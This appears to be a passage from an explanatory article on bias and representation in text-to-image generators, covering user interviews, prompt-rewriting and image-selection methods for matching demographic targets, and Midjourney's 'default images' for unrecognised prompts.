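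Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 14 users about images of people who shared their nationality or gender. The users had different expectations of whom the images should show. A British woman who saw results for "a person from the UK" had expected "somewhat of a split between men and women" but saw mostly men. An Indian man from a city thought it made sense for most of the images to show rural people, because most Indians live in the countryside, but he had hoped to see one or two people like himself among the 50. An Indigenous woman from Bangladesh knew that her community was small but was disappointed that it didn't appear at all.

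The British woman expected something close to an even split, and the Indian man expected something close to the population's mix. The output matched neither expectation because the model repeatedly returned the most common type. A Canadian man of Asian descent found nobody like himself in two sets of images, which he described as "tall white guys with beards".

When the prompt specified only a front-facing photo of "a woman from Venezuela", eight of the 50 images were black squares because a filter had classified the pictures as too sexual to display. Some of the women in the remaining images were partly undressed. The model had learned to associate Venezuelan women with sexual images, and the filter hid the worst results but couldn't make the model produce ordinary ones.

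Fourteen people can't represent their countries, and the researchers don't suggest they do. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is also several generations old, so the study is better evidence of how users react to a skewed set of images than of what current systems return.

### Rewriting the prompt to meet a target

Since no target suits everyone, a system could let users choose their own. In Nizam and Davis's method, the user can ask for an even split, a mix that matches the statistics of a particular region, or any other mix. GPT-4o looks up the relevant figures and reports its sources and confidence. It then writes several versions of the prompt, such as "a doctor with light skin" and "a doctor with dark skin", and the system generates a set number of images from each. If GPT-4o can't find reliable figures, as with "a smiling person", the system uses an even spread of skin tones unless the user chooses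 something else.

Nizam and Davis tested this method on four older image generators. For high-status jobs such as doctor and chief executive, 69% of the people in one model's images originally had the second-lightest of six skin types, and less than 2% had either of the two darkest. With an even split as the target, those shares became 27% and 30%. The method needs no retraining and adds 0.3 to 0.5 seconds for each new prompt.

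Adding words for different groups to a prompt can overcorrect. EntiGen, an earlier method, gave 77.9% of the people in high-status jobs one of the two darkest skin types, compared with the third expected from an even split. Nizam and Davis think this happens because the captions of training images mention dark skin more often than light skin, which they seldom mention. A request for dark skin therefore has a strong effect, while a request for light skin has little.

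The method also has weaknesses. The statistics from GPT-4o may be wrong, and describing a person's skin might also change their clothes or the background. A user could also choose a target that excludes a group.

In Peinl's simpler version, the language model turns one request into up to four varied prompts without a target from the user. When ChatGPT rewrote prompts about jobs, the share of white people in Stable Diffusion 3.5's images fell from 74.6% to 41.4%. But the language models were setting the targets instead. Most specified a woman in two of four pictures of doctors, and none specified a woman in more than one of four pictures of soldiers. Peinl thought these targets seemed right, but a user who saw only the pictures wouldn't know that a language model had set them.

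Rewriting can also interfere with a prompt that was already good. When Peinl tried it on long, carefully written prompts from an online community, the results sometimes departed from what the writer had intended.

### Selecting from a larger set of images

A system can also leave the prompt unchanged and choose among the generated images. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (Jiang, Austern and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first draws a random list of the people to show, with probabilities set by the user's target. It then generates images until it can fill every place on the list.

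The expected number of attempts for a single image is the sum, over all groups, of the group's target share divided by its share in the model's output. For the hypothetical nurse, an even split would take:

0.50 ÷ 0.98 + 0.50 ÷ 0.02 = 25.5 attempts

Matching the workforce's mix would take an average of 0.88 ÷ 0.98 + 0.12 ÷ 0.02, or about 6.9, generated images for each one kept. Six of those 6.9 come from generating images until a man appears. If the model never produced a male nurse, selecting from its images could not match the workforce's mix.

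When a prompt doesn't specify gender, age or race, an image generator can show a narrow range of people. Jiang and colleagues used a model called HiDream to generate 1,000 headshots of "a person working in medicine or healthcare". They sorted the images into 16 groups by gender, age and race, but only three groups appeared, all young women. When the prompt told the model to pick a group at random, five groups appeared, again all women. Language models also have trouble choosing at random.

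Naming the group in the prompt worked much better. HiDream then produced images of all 16 groups, and 97.4% of the images matched the request. Selecting from these images corrected nearly all of the remaining error, but required generating about three images for each one returned. The ratio was also about three for a second model and about five for a third.

Pictures of several people were much harder. When the prompt specified the gender, age and race mix of three medical workers, only 21.9% of HiDream's images matched it, so a system would have to discard far more images. The method also depends on correct labels. In these tests, GPT-5.5 labeled each person by the group they appeared to belong to, and any mistakes would carry over into the final set.

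### Midjourney's "default images"

Sometimes the prompt does say what the user wants, but in words the model doesn't recognize. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) found that when this happens in the image generator Midjourney, unrelated prompts could produce nearly the same picture, which they call a default image.

Researchers wrote 130 prompts that an image generator was unlikely to recognise, including invented names, misspelled words, web addresses, and words in Finnish and Tagalog. Ten default images kept recurring in the results, among them a portrait of a woman with a bird in place of a hat. The Tagalog words for "child", "dog" and "fire" all produced the same few kinds of image. Changing the style altered the look of a default image but not its subject. In longer prompts, the words the model did know usually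 determined the picture, so most users would rarely see a default image.

To find out whether this happened in ordinary use, Simonen and colleagues analysed 757,728 images that Midjourney users had generated from prompts of up to 25 characters between July 2022 and March 2025. About 4.8% belonged to clusters of similar images made from dissimilar prompts. Because the sample excluded longer prompts, this isn't the rate for Midjourney overall. The sample also stops at version 6.1, and the researchers expect default images to become rarer as models learn more words.

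A language model can reply that a word is unclear, but Midjourney returned a polished picture with no sign of a problem. Simonen and colleagues suggest that image generators should mark the words they couldn't interpret or ask the user to explain them.

People don't always notice when an image was generated without part of its prompt. In an online study, 48 participants saw four images with their prompts and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. A default image averaged 2.4, while an image that matched its prompt averaged 4.6. For the other two, the researchers had secretly replaced part of the prompt with a nonsense word before generating the image. One, which was supposed to include leaves and flowers, averaged 2.6. The other was supposed to show a woman with a raven on her head. The model never received the word "raven", but the picture looked almost as if a raven could be there, and it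 averaged 4.9, slightly more than the image that matched its prompt.
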